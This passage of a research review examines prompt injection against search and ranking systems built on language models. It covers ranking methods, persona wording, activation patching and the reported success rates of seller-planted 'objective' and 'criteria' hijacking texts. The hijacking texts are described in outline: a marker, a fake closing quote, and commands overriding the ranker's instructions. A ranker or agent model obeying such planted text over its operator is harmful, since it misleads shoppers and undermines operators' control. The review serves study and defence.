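# Prompt injection through persona and role framing in search and ranking systems built on language models

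## How language models rank search results, and three meanings of "role"

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. Text from an untrusted source enters the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user or the operator (whoever runs the system and writes its standing prompt). Search engines, shopping assistants and question-answering systems face this risk because they increasingly use language models to judge the relevance of documents written by strangers.

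Some of these attacks rely on identity. The planted text may describe the model as a particular kind of judge, appear to come from a participant in the conversation, or imitate a voice that normally carries authority. Whether this changes a search result's rank depends on how the system ranks results and where the planted text appears in the model's input. Researchers also use the word "role" for three different things, which it helps to keep separate.

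### From query to answer

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a "quiet blender for smoothies", and four pages in its collection bear on the request:

- Page A reports a test in which a particular blender made smoothies at a low, measured noise level.
- Page B is a shop's page for a blender with a "whisper motor", followed by customer reviews.
- Page C explains how manufacturers measure kitchen noise and names no blender.
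- Page D sells a coffee grinder, and its text happens to include the words "quiet", "blender" and "smoothies".

A retriever picks these four out of a very large collection. It has to use little computation per page, so it usually either applies a formula such as BM25, which scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight, or compares compact numerical summaries of the query and of each page. Neither method involves close reading, and page D is selected because of its vocabulary. A ranker, which here means a language model prompted to order documents by relevance to a query, then sorts the short list. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes this division of labour as common in real search systems. Its benchmark has 8.8 million passages, and running a large model on all of them for every query would be too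 expensive.

In an assistant, a generator, also a language model, then reads the top few documents and writes the answer. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalize the whole pipeline in *Can It Reach the Generator?* and run it on an Amazon product-search collection. The retriever returns ten products, the ranker reorders them, and the generator receives the top five and recommends three. An attacker who edits one document therefore needs the retriever to still return it, the ranker to put it in the top five, and the generator to recommend it. An edit that helps at one stage can hurt at another, since text aimed at the ranker also dilutes the words that matched the query.

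Being recommended by a shopping assistant is probably worth some effort to sellers. Yin and colleagues note that, according to Amazon, shoppers who use its assistant Rufus are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Shoppers who already plan to buy may be more likely to use Rufus, so the figure does not measure the assistant's influence, but it gives sellers a reason to care what Rufus recommends.

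### Four ways of asking for a ranking

The rankers discussed here need no special training. The operator's software fills a template with the query and one or more documents, sends it to a general-purpose model, and extracts a ranking from the reply. The four usual ways to do this differ in how many documents share a prompt.

In **pointwise** ranking, the prompt contains the query and a single document, and asks whether the document answers the query. The software scores the document using both the reply and its probability. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as 1 + p(Yes) if the model outputs "Yes" and 1 − p(No) if it outputs "No". If page A gets a "Yes" with probability 0.9, it scores 1.9; if page D gets a "No" with probability 0.95, it scores 0.05. A variant measures how probable the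 query would be as a question about the document. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. The operator also has to trust that a 0.90 from one call and a 0.91 from another are comparable. Qin and colleagues consider such comparability very hard to achieve and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative order.

Their alternative, **pairwise** ranking, has the model choose the more relevant of two documents in the prompt by outputting "Passage A" or "Passage B". Because models can favour whichever passage comes first, the software repeats each comparison with the order swapped. A document that wins both times gets one point; if the answers conflict, each document gets half a point. If page A beats the other three, page B beats C and D, and the answers for C and D conflict, the scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Four documents need twelve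 model calls, and a hundred need 9,900. A sorting algorithm can skip most of these comparisons.

**Setwise** ranking extends the comparison to a small set. The prompt contains, for example, three or four labeled documents, and the model outputs the label of the most relevant one. A sorting algorithm again combines the choices from different sets. If the model's probabilities are available, one call can also order the whole set by the probability of each label. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, after finding that pairwise ranking was accurate but slow and pointwise ranking was fast but less accurate.

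In **listwise** ranking, the model outputs the entire order at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, a widely used ranker in which the model outputs a string such as "[2] > [3] > [1]". Long lists did not fit in the input of the models of the time, so the software ranks a window of twenty documents at the bottom of the list, moves the window up by ten, and repeats until it reaches the top. Good documents move up with the window. The output can be faulty. Over 97 queries, GPT-3.5 left passages out of its lists 153 times, while GPT-4 did so once but returned a refusal instead of a ranking 11 times.

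| Method | Documents in one prompt | Model's output | Calls to rank 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one | "Yes" or "No", with its probability | 100 |
| Pairwise | two | label of the better document | 9,900 for all pairs in both orders; fewer with sorting |
| Setwise | a small set | label of the best document | about 123 for the top ten, with sets of three |
| Listwise | a window of about 20 | all labels in order | 10 |

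The setwise figure comes from *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the much longer inputs that current models accept. The software shows the model all hundred candidates, has it pick the best and the worst, removes both and repeats, producing a complete ranking in fifty calls. This takes an average of 42 seconds per query, which is too slow for live search. *SPD* (2026) derives the full ranking from the model's internal states in one pass, but it needs a trained component, and the paper still presents the four prompting methods as the established alternatives.

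For an attacker, the number of documents in the prompt matters more than the number of calls. In pointwise ranking, the prompt contains the query, the operator's instruction and a single document, so text planted in that document can only try to raise its own score. The other methods put rival documents in the same prompt, so planted text can also target the comparison between them. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves pointwise ranking out of its tests because the attacks it studies target preferences between documents. The whole-pool design may add another exposure, because a planted passage stays in the prompt each round until the model has placed it and could influence the order of the other documents in the meantime. This is an inference from the design, since Li and colleagues measured cost and accuracy but ran no attacks.

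### Measuring a ranking and measuring an attack

Most studies report the quality of a ranking as nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It starts from human judgements. In the benchmark of Craswell and colleagues, assessors grade each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to it and containing the exact answer). The measure divides each grade by a discount that grows with the position *i*, and adds up the results:

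DCG@10 = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to 10

Dividing this by the sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose pages A, B, C and D have grades 3, 2, 1 and 0. The discounts for the first four positions are 1, 1.585, 2 and 2.322. Positions five to ten are empty, so they add nothing.

| Order shown | DCG@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (ideal) | 3 + 1.26 + 0.50 + 0 = 4.76 | 1.00 |
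| B, A, C, D | 2 + 1.89 + 0.50 + 0 = 4.39 | 0.92 |
| D, A, B, C | 0 + 1.89 + 1.00 + 0.43 = 3.32 | 0.70 |

Li and colleagues report an average score of 0.493 for BM25 alone on two standard test sets, and 0.733 for their best setwise ranker, which uses a model with 27 billion parameters. The language model therefore adds about 0.24, which is less than the drop in the last row, where page D reaches the top for this one query.

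Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacked document gains the position the attacker wanted. Yin and colleagues first run the model on clean documents and choose a target from those it did not prefer. They then add the attack text to the target and run the model again. The attack succeeds if the model now picks the target (pairwise and setwise) or puts it first (listwise). The count excludes replies that the software cannot parse.

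The two measures can disagree, as the table shows. If the owner of page B plants text and overtakes page A, the attack succeeds completely, but nDCG@10 falls by only 0.08. If the seller of the coffee grinder does the same, the attack counts as equally successful, but the shopper is much worse off. Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare unless the target position is the same. In the pipeline study by the same group, success at the last stage means the generator includes the product among its three recommendations, which is a looser condition than first place.

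### One stream of tokens

In all four methods, the model receives the documents and the rest of its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Chat systems structure the sequence by assigning each stretch of text a chat role, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The operator's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for the person's messages, and *assistant* for the model's replies. A template then joins the messages into one sequence. It inserts a reserved token and the role's name before each message, and another reserved token after it. Some templates include the name in the opening token. These reserved tokens are the role markers. The template ends the sequence by opening an empty assistant turn, and the model continues from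 there.

Systems that fetch web pages or call other programs add a *tool* role for the results. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the roles also encode privilege. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking, but there is no barrier like the one that separates two users' files on a computer, because tokens from every turn enter the same computation.

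The protection a document's label could offer depends on which label the operator's software gives it. In RankGPT, that label is "user". The system turn holds one sentence, which introduces the model as "RankGPT, an intelligent assistant that can rank passages" by their relevance. A user turn then gives the number of passages and the query, and an assistant turn asks for the passages. Each passage follows in its own user turn, and an assistant turn acknowledges each one. The software inserts all these assistant turns from a script, so the model generates none of them. A last user turn repeats the query, asks for the ranking and specifies the format.

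So the text of page D, which a seller of coffee grinders wrote, carries the same user label as the instruction to rank. The markers don't distinguish the operator's template from the seller's text. The layout dates from 2023, when the question was whether chat models could rank at all. RankGPT's listwise method remains in use, and Yin and colleagues chose it for their 2026 pipeline because it gave the best balance of accuracy and cost in their preliminary tests.

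### Three things called "role"

RankGPT's opening sentence is a *persona sentence*, which tells the model who it is or how well it works. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the task instruction, which covers what the model should do rather than the capacity in which it should do it. In practice the two overlap, since a sentence that calls the model a ranking assistant also partly states the task. When the operator writes the persona sentence, its wording affects ranking quality, sometimes by a lot.

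A text's *chat role* is the party the markers attribute it to. The operator's software assigns this role, and the text's content doesn't change it. A recipe in a user turn, for example, has the chat role of user.

In the third sense, a role is a claim about who wrote some text. A *role declaration* is ordinary text that attributes words to a particular party without any marker to back it up, such as a line in a product description stating that the next paragraph is from the user. Text can also make this claim implicitly, by copying the way users, operators or the model itself usually write.

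All three meanings of "role" can apply to one paragraph. Suppose the owner of page B adds a note, written as if it came from the search company, telling the ranker that it is a kitchen specialist who highly values whisper motors. In RankGPT's layout, the note's chat role is user, its role declaration is system, and its persona sentence describes the assistant. A study that varies only one of these does not show the effects of the others. In particular, experiments on the operator's own persona sentence do not show what the same sentence would do inside a document.

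The phrase "role token" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for the words of the persona sentence, such as "expert" or "unreliable". Elsewhere it means the reserved markers, which Ye and colleagues call role tags and Lambert calls special tokens. A proposal to "monitor role tokens" could therefore mean watching for words that describe an identity or for reserved tokens where they do not belong, which are quite different engineering tasks. "Persona words" and "role markers" are less ambiguous names.

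### Who can write what

| Party | Text under their control | Place in RankGPT's layout | What injection could gain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | standing prompt, template, markers, scripted replies | every turn | nothing; the attack displaces the operator's instructions |
| User | the query, and anything pasted into it | user turns | a look at the hidden prompt, or results the operator restricts |
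| Website owner or seller | a whole document, including text that visitors cannot see | user turns | rank, sales, or an audience for a scam or propaganda |
| Contributor of reviews | part of a document that somebody else owns | user turns | a lift for one product or damage to a rival |

The reviewer is the oddest case because page B's owner may be honest and still host planted text. A competitor could use the review box to push page B down. How well this works in practice is less clear than the table might suggest, because each document in the product collection that Yin and colleagues use consists of a title and bullet points, which the seller writes. Their results therefore apply most directly to sellers.

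Attackers also differ in how much access they have. Some write a fixed text without any feedback from the system. Others can query the system, or one like it, and refine the text based on its responses. A few methods assume the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for an open model but not for a closed commercial one.

A prompt injection is *direct* when the person typing to the model is the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which the attacker has no access to the conversation and leaves text where the system is likely to retrieve it, such as on a website, in a social media post or in an email. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the reader, could steer the Bing chatbot built into Microsoft's browser. They list possible uses, including slanting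 summaries, hiding particular sources, inserting undisclosed advertising and recommending phishing sites. They also describe a borderline case in which an unsuspecting user copies text from an attacker's site and pastes it into the chat.

Ye and colleagues equate direct injection with the user's channel and indirect injection with the tool channel. That fits an agent that receives web pages as tool output. It does not fit RankGPT, where the text planted on page B is indirect, because someone other than the user wrote it, but arrives in a user turn. The role markers would give even a model that had learnt perfectly to follow user turns and never follow instructions in tool output no reason to distrust the planted text.

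## How a persona in the system's own prompt changes relevance judgements

Among the prompts of early language-model rankers, only RankGPT's had a persona sentence. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* because it made comparisons between ranking methods hard to trust. If RankGPT beat a pairwise ranker, the reason might be its listwise method or the persona sentence that opened its prompt.

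To separate the two, they split the published prompts into components: the task instruction, the output format, tone words (from "please" to a threat of punishment), the persona sentence, and the order of the pieces. Recombining these gave 1,248 prompts (768 pointwise, 288 listwise, 144 setwise and 48 pairwise). They ran every prompt with five open models on three test collections, which took more than 12,400 GPU hours. The persona component was either RankGPT's sentence or nothing.

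Five models and three collections give fifteen winning prompts for each ranking method. The persona sentence appears in some of them:

| Method | Winning prompts that contain the persona sentence |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | 12 of 15 |
| Pairwise | 10 of 15 |
| Setwise | 8 of 15 |
| Listwise | 2 of 15 |

Half of the prompts contained the sentence, so if it made no difference, it should appear in seven or eight of the fifteen winners. The pairwise and setwise counts are compatible with that. The pointwise count probably isn't, and the listwise count is even further off, in the other direction. The listwise result is odd because the sentence comes from a listwise ranker. The counts show only which prompt came first, not how much the sentence contributed to its score.

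The overall wording of the prompt mattered a great deal, especially for pointwise rankers. With Flan-T5-XXL on one collection, four published pointwise prompts scored from 0.330 to 0.653 in nDCG@10. Differences that large can exceed those between ranking methods.

### Three slots and 300 combinations

Wang, Qi and colleagues varied the wording of the persona sentence. Their template begins "You are a [adjective] search assistant that [modal verb] rank passages [adverb]" and then names relevance to the query as the criterion. A positive persona fills the slots with words such as "logical", "can" and "carefully", and a negative one with words such as "unreliable", "will" and "wrongly". They tried 300 combinations, covering pointwise and pairwise ranking with three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B (used for most of the analysis), Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The data came from MS MARCO (web passages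 paired with real search queries), Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and the TREC 2019 benchmark of Craswell and colleagues.

On the TREC 2019 queries, nDCG@10 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 across the negative personas. BM25 alone averages 0.493 on two similar test sets, so some negative personas left the ranker usable, while others made it far worse than BM25 alone. The spread of 0.46 is nearly twice the improvement over BM25 from Li and colleagues' best setwise ranker.

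Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce a score of 0.094, because even a random shuffle of the candidates would put some good passages in the top ten. The model was more likely doing what the sentence described and ranking the passages wrongly. If so, the worst personas worked more as instructions than as identities, and the template contains elements of both.

In some pairwise settings, however, negative personas beat the baseline prompt. They therefore do not reliably produce bad rankings, and an operator who chooses persona wording by how sensible it sounds could easily choose wrong.

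*RankSteer* (Wang, Chen and Verberne, 2026) ran the same three models as pointwise rankers, once without a persona sentence and once with one that contained no praise or blame, which was the template above with its three slots left empty.

| Model | TREC 2020, without → with | Average of eight other collections, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 → 0.623 | 0.413 → 0.454 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.490 → 0.508 | 0.394 → 0.402 |
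| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.620 → 0.616 | 0.323 → 0.333 |

Llama gains 0.04 on the eight collections. All the other changes are below 0.02, and one is a small loss. Just giving the model an identity has little effect, and the large swings come from the loaded words.

### Which models react

All three of these models are small by 2026 standards, and a study of assessors provides direct evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is unusually easy to sway. Assessors are models that grade documents so that researchers can compare search systems. They make much the same judgement as a pointwise ranker, but offline. In that study, *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) put a persona in front of a fixed grading prompt and measured how far each search system moved in the resulting ranking of systems.

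The personas tested were all competent in some way. One was a professional search quality rater and another a checker of evidence. Others had expertise that matched the query or deliberately did not, such as a designer of nightclub interiors assessing results for a question about school testing. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assessor, adding a persona changed a system's rank by an average of 5.2 places out of 59 on the TREC 2020 queries. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the average change was 0.8 places. The professional rater persona did not bring the smaller model closer to the human grades on any of the 54 queries.

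Model size does not explain everything, because on a second collection with longer, more open-ended queries, the large Llama moved systems by 2.2 places, slightly more than the small Qwen did. Still, the range that Wang, Qi and colleagues found probably overstates the effect the same words would have on a larger model. We don't know by how much, because none of the personas in the assessor study told the model to do the job badly.

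The effect of a persona also seems to depend on the kind of judgement. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models mark solutions to problems as correct or incorrect, and tested six personas, including a strict judge and a lenient one, on the best of them. Accuracy changed by at most 0.55%. These models were given a reference answer. Relevance judgements have no reference answer, so a persona has more room to influence them.

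Results from other tasks are mixed, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects on accuracy in earlier work as small and hard to predict. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short expert persona lowered the score on a standard multiple-choice exam from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%.

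A persona can change many individual judgements while barely changing average accuracy. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) compared answers to the same algebra problems with and without a persona. The persona turned 15.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.8% from right to wrong, so overall accuracy rose by only two points even though almost a third of the answers had flipped. Operators mostly care about the average, but a persona that barely changes nDCG@10 could still matter to a seller, who cares about how the system judges one page.

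### Activation patching, step by step

Scores show that persona words change a model's relevance judgements, but not how. To find out how, Wang, Qi and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another to identify which parts account for the difference between them.

A language model processes its input in layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activations. Small components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model computes its answer from the activations of the last token. Patching then takes three runs:

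1. In the *clean run*, the model reads a prompt with a positive persona, and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, it reads the same query and passage with a negative persona. Only the three persona words differ, so every token has a counterpart in the clean run.
3. In the *patched run*, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the stored ones and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

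If the judgement moves back towards the clean one, the chosen place carries some of the persona's effect. Repeating this for each layer and each part of the prompt shows where the effect is.

The measure uses logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For a relevant page, the logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The normalised score of a patch is:

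score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose page A, the one with the measured noise test, gets a logit difference of 3 under the positive persona and −1 under the negative one. If only "Yes" and "No" count, the probability of "Yes" is 95% under the first and 27% under the second. A patch at one place raises the corrupted run's logit difference from −1 to 2, which makes the probability of "Yes" 88%. The score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so restoring that place reverses three quarters of the drop. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's logit difference. The scores of different places need not add up to 1, because the same signal can pass through several of them in turn.

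### The path from persona to verdict

In the early layers, the persona's effect is at the persona words. In the middle layers it reaches the task instruction, and by the final layers it is concentrated at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The query and passage tokens carry very little of it at any layer.

This may mean that the model first combines the persona with the instruction to work out how to judge, then applies the result when it gives its verdict. The persona does not seem to change how the model reads the passage. In pairwise ranking, the interaction between persona and documents was slightly stronger but still limited. Results on Natural Questions were similar to those on MS MARCO.

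Restoring the adverb improved the verdict most, restoring the adjective helped less, and restoring the modal verb had almost no effect. Wang, Qi and colleagues suggest that the adjective mostly describes ability ("reliable", "clumsy"), while the adverb guides how the model carries out the task ("accurately", "wrongly"). This fits the suspicion that the worst personas act as instructions. But the template always puts the adverb last of the three words, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of word type from that of position.

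Patching attention heads one at a time gave only small scores, which suggests that no single head carries the persona by itself. The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring heads. If those heads carry the persona, switching them off should make a ranker with a positive persona perform worse and one with a negative persona perform better.

That broadly happened, but the effect was uneven. Disabling a single attention head sometimes had a large effect, especially under negative personas. Heads acting at the last token mattered most, while those acting at the query and passage hardly mattered. The pattern was more consistent when the model reranked ten passages for each TREC 2019 query than when it judged single passages, probably because noise in individual judgements averages out over a list.

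A head can score low in patching and still matter when it is missing. Patching tests whether restoring that one head's clean activation is enough to fix a corrupted run, while removing the head tests whether the run still works without it.

The persona signal followed the same overall route in the other two models, but at different layers. In Mistral, it began interacting with the instruction earlier and continued across more layers. In Qwen, this interaction began only around layer 20 of 28. Anyone reading the persona signal from a fixed layer would therefore have to find the right layer for each model.

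### Contrasting personas as a steering direction

*RankSteer* builds on these results by treating the difference between good and bad personas as a direction in the model's activations. For each model, it uses three pairs of personas from the earlier study. The model reads the same query and passage once with the positive persona and once with the negative persona of each pair, and the method subtracts one set of last-token activations from the other. Averaging these differences at each layer gives the raw role direction for that layer.

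The method removes from the role direction any overlap with two other directions. The decision direction runs from "No" to "Yes" as represented in the model's output layer. The evidence direction captures the other differences between relevant and irrelevant passages. This leaves only the part of the persona contrast that neither direction covers.

During ranking, the method corrects the activations of the last token at every layer. For the decision direction, it removes this share of the component:

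share removed = α + γ × *g*

Here *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the strength of the role signal, and α and γ are constants tuned on other queries. For Llama, α is 0.60 and γ is 0.04, so the correction removes between 60% and 64% of the component. The role signal changes the amount only within that range.

In a test on 38 queries, the uncorrected ranker scored 0.680. Correcting along the decision and evidence directions raised the score to 0.706, and adding the role direction raised it to 0.710. This last gain is small because the design gives the role signal only a small part, so it should not be taken as a measure of how strongly personas affect the model. The negative personas in the earlier study are better evidence of that.

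Operators can use steering but sellers can't, because it requires access to the model's activations and sellers can only supply text. Nobody has shown whether persona text inside a passage moves the activations along the steering direction, and a detector built on that direction would work only if it does.

### From the operator's sentence to a planted one

All these ranking and grading experiments change the operator's prompt and leave the documents alone. The patching result, that passage tokens carry almost none of the persona's effect, therefore doesn't rule out an effect from persona text placed in a passage.

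The text about the coffee grinder on page D is identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so the activations of its tokens can differ only in what they picked up from the operator's persona sentence. Patching them swaps only that difference. The low score therefore means that the operator's persona does not work by changing how the model reads the page. It does not show whether the same is true of a persona sentence that the seller writes into page D. Some of the page's tokens would then be persona words themselves, and the study includes no such run.

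Patching can find strong effects at a document when the document is what changes. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, had models choose the best of four web sources for a query and appended text to one source that urged the model to favour it. In four families of open models, a few attention heads in the middle layers carried most of the effect. These heads copied whichever option they attended to, and the planted text redirected their attention. The result shows that text in a document can influence the model's choice, but the planted text was a command, so the question about personas remains open.

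The order of the prompt gives planted text some advantages. *RankSteer* uses a pointwise template that puts the operator's persona sentence first, then the passage, then the query and the question about relevance. In these models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a persona sentence in the passage could not change the activations of the operator's sentence. But it could change those of the question and the last token, where the operator's persona has its effect. It is unclear which persona would have more influence there.

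The chat role of planted text might help the operator by weakening the text's effect. Hu and colleagues moved expert personas between the system turn and the user turn. The placement mattered in models trained to give system prompts special weight, such as Llama, but made hardly any difference in Qwen. RankGPT puts every passage in a user turn, so a planted persona would presumably have somewhat less effect on models like Llama and only slightly less on models like Qwen. But Hu and colleagues compared two placements that both belong to trusted parties. A model may treat a sentence in the middle of a product description as text to judge rather than an instruction to follow.

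Operators want personas that improve judgement across all documents, while a seller who plants a persona wants a better position for a single document. In pointwise ranking, this difference could favour the seller. Suppose page A has a 90% probability of "Yes" and page B, with its "whisper motor", has 80%, and that a persona that makes the model more lenient adds 1 to the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits.

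| Where the lenient persona is | Page A | Page B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 80% | A |
| Operator's prompt, so it applies to both | 96% | 92% | A |
| Page B only | 90% | 92% | B |

A lenient persona in the operator's prompt raises the scores of both pages, so their order stays the same. Mohtadi and colleagues saw something like this in their assessors: personas mostly made the grading stricter or milder, and with the stronger models the order of the search systems largely held. If an attacker planted the same persona on page B, it would affect only the prompt that contains page B, and only that page's score would rise. A persona that looks harmless when the operator tests it could therefore be useful to an attacker. This is an inference from how pointwise ranking works, and the shift of 1 in the example is invented.

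In pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, a persona that makes the model more lenient would not help the seller, because rival pages share the prompt and would benefit too. The seller would need a persona that changes the criterion, such as a specialist who prizes quiet motors, or one that reverses the judgement. Reversal would help the coffee grinder page and hurt page A, which deserves to win. The operator-side results suggest that a single sentence can make some models reverse their judgements, but those models were small, and the sentence was placed where instructions normally appear.

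No known study measures how planting a persona sentence in a document affects the document's rank. The nearest test concerns agents, which call programs and act on the results. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) hid a harmful request in the output of the first tool that an agent called, and varied the wording around it across 20 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini carried out the request in 5 scenarios when the wording was neutral, 12 when it claimed authority, and 15 when it assigned the model a new mode of operation that required the action.

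Rashidi reports no statistically significant differences, but tested each wording only against the authority version. Fisher's exact test on persona versus neutral wording (15 against 5) gives a probability of about 0.4% for a gap at least this large if wording made no difference. The effect is probably real for this model, which is small and dated. Claude Haiku, the other model in the study, carried out none of the requests phrased with authority, and Rashidi did not try the persona wording on it.

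A second result from agents is harder to interpret because it is a share of successful injections rather than a success rate. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), role-play or storytelling accounts for 154 of 948 successful injections (16.2%). Three of the other four categories each account for nearly a quarter, which suggests that role-play was not the dominant technique.

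Both results also mix identity with instruction. Rashidi's persona text named an action the model must take, just as "wrongly" in a negative persona specifies how to rank. A cleaner experiment would plant a sentence that only describes the model, with no request or adverb, and compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. The neutral sentence is necessary because any added text changes a passage and may lower its relevance. This experiment would take little work with the existing templates. It would have to test pointwise and comparative rankers separately, since the persona that helps a seller probably differs between them.

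## Documents that give the ranker instructions

Researchers have not yet tested planted persona sentences on rankers, but two groups have measured the effects of planted commands. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, wrote two short texts that a seller could add to any page, and Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models and collections. Both texts address the model as "the assistant", the name of its chat role. This identifies the recipient of the commands but doesn't describe it, as a persona sentence would.

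### Two attacks built around a marker

Each text starts with a marker, an unusual string that appears in no other document. The seller can't know whether the software will present the page as Passage A, Passage B or the third item in a list, so the planted commands refer to the page as the passage that contains the marker.

A closing quotation mark follows. The pairwise template that Qian and colleagues use puts each passage between quotation marks, so whatever comes after the seller's own quotation mark looks as if it lies outside the passage. Next come a heading in capitals that announces instructions for the assistant, and a short list of commands. The two attacks differ only in these commands:

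- *Decision objective hijacking* replaces the task. Its commands cancel all earlier instructions, forbid the model to pick the more relevant passage, and order it to output only the letter of the passage with the marker.
- *Decision criteria hijacking* keeps the task but redefines relevance. Its commands make the marked passage the most relevant one regardless of its content, and put the marker above every other factor. They don't cancel earlier instructions.

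Suppose a pairwise ranker compares page A, which has the measured noise test, with page D, the coffee grinder, and D's seller has planted one of these texts. Under objective hijacking, the model looks for the marker and outputs page D's label. Under criteria hijacking, it still answers the operator's question, but judges by the marker and outputs the same label. The software can't distinguish either reply from a legitimate one. Swapping the order of the pages doesn't help, because the marker moves with page D.

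Criteria hijacking works unchanged in a listwise prompt, because a model that applies the new definition puts the marked passage first and can order the rest as usual. Objective hijacking needs adapting because a single letter is not a ranking. The seller has to know the output format and ask for a reply that fits it. Qian and colleagues therefore class objective hijacking as a grey-box attack, which requires some knowledge of the system, and criteria hijacking as a black-box attack, which requires none.

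### Results by model and ranking method

Qian and colleagues used the TREC 2019 and 2020 collections, with up to 4,096 instances for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and collection. For pairwise ranking, they paired a passage that assessors had graded 3 with a lower-graded one and attacked the lower-graded passage. For listwise ranking, they built lists of four passages and attacked the least relevant. For setwise ranking, they attacked all passages with grade 0, and the attack succeeded if the model picked any of them.

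The table gives their success rates on TREC 2019, in percent:

| Model | Pairwise, objective | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, objective | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, objective | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 3.1 | 92.1 | 69.4 | 16.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 20.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.3 | 98.2 | 91.3 | 96.9 | 49.1 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 52.0 | 97.6 |
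| Gemma-3-12B | 99.1 | 91.6 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 45.3 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6 | 71.0 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 79.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 99.9 |

Most of these rates are above 90%. The smallest Qwen model reverses its pairwise choice almost every time under objective hijacking, but in only 3% of cases under criteria hijacking. Objective hijacking only requires the model to find a marker, which is easy. The model may be too small to apply a new definition of relevance while comparing two passages, as criteria hijacking requires, though neither research group tested this explanation.

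A small test on real web pages gave much weaker results. Qian and colleagues took the top ten Google results for each of ten queries on popular topics and added text redefining relevance to the end of the page that the model had ranked last. Over eleven versions of the pairwise prompt, the page rose by an average of 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 places with Llama-3-70B, so it would typically still be in the lower half of the list. The larger model also resisted better here, contrary to the paper's main claim that stronger models are more vulnerable. Ten queries are too few to be conclusive, but web pages are closer to what a search engine reads than benchmark passages of about fifty words.

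### Repeating the experiment

Yin and colleagues used the original code and the same number of instances. Their pairwise and setwise success rates differed from the original rates by less than six percentage points on average, but some individual results differed much more. For Qwen3-8B under criteria hijacking, the pairwise rate fell from 27% to 8% and the setwise rate rose from 62% to 84%.

Yin and colleagues also found an error in the original listwise prompt for objective hijacking, which made models produce invalid output. After contacting Qian and colleagues, they ran a corrected version. The success rate fell from 79% to 55% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 59% to 40% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose from 45% to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Because the corrected text no longer matched the text used in the pairwise and setwise tests, they dropped listwise objective hijacking from further analysis.

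The listwise objective column in the table above therefore deserves little weight. Gemma-3-27B's 95% is especially unreliable because it rests on only 256 valid replies. Invalid replies remained common even after the correction. Llama-3.3-70B replied validly in 2,919 of 4,096 instances, so its 55% corresponds to 39% of all attempts. An invalid reply doesn't help the seller, but it leaves the operator without a ranking.

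### Model size

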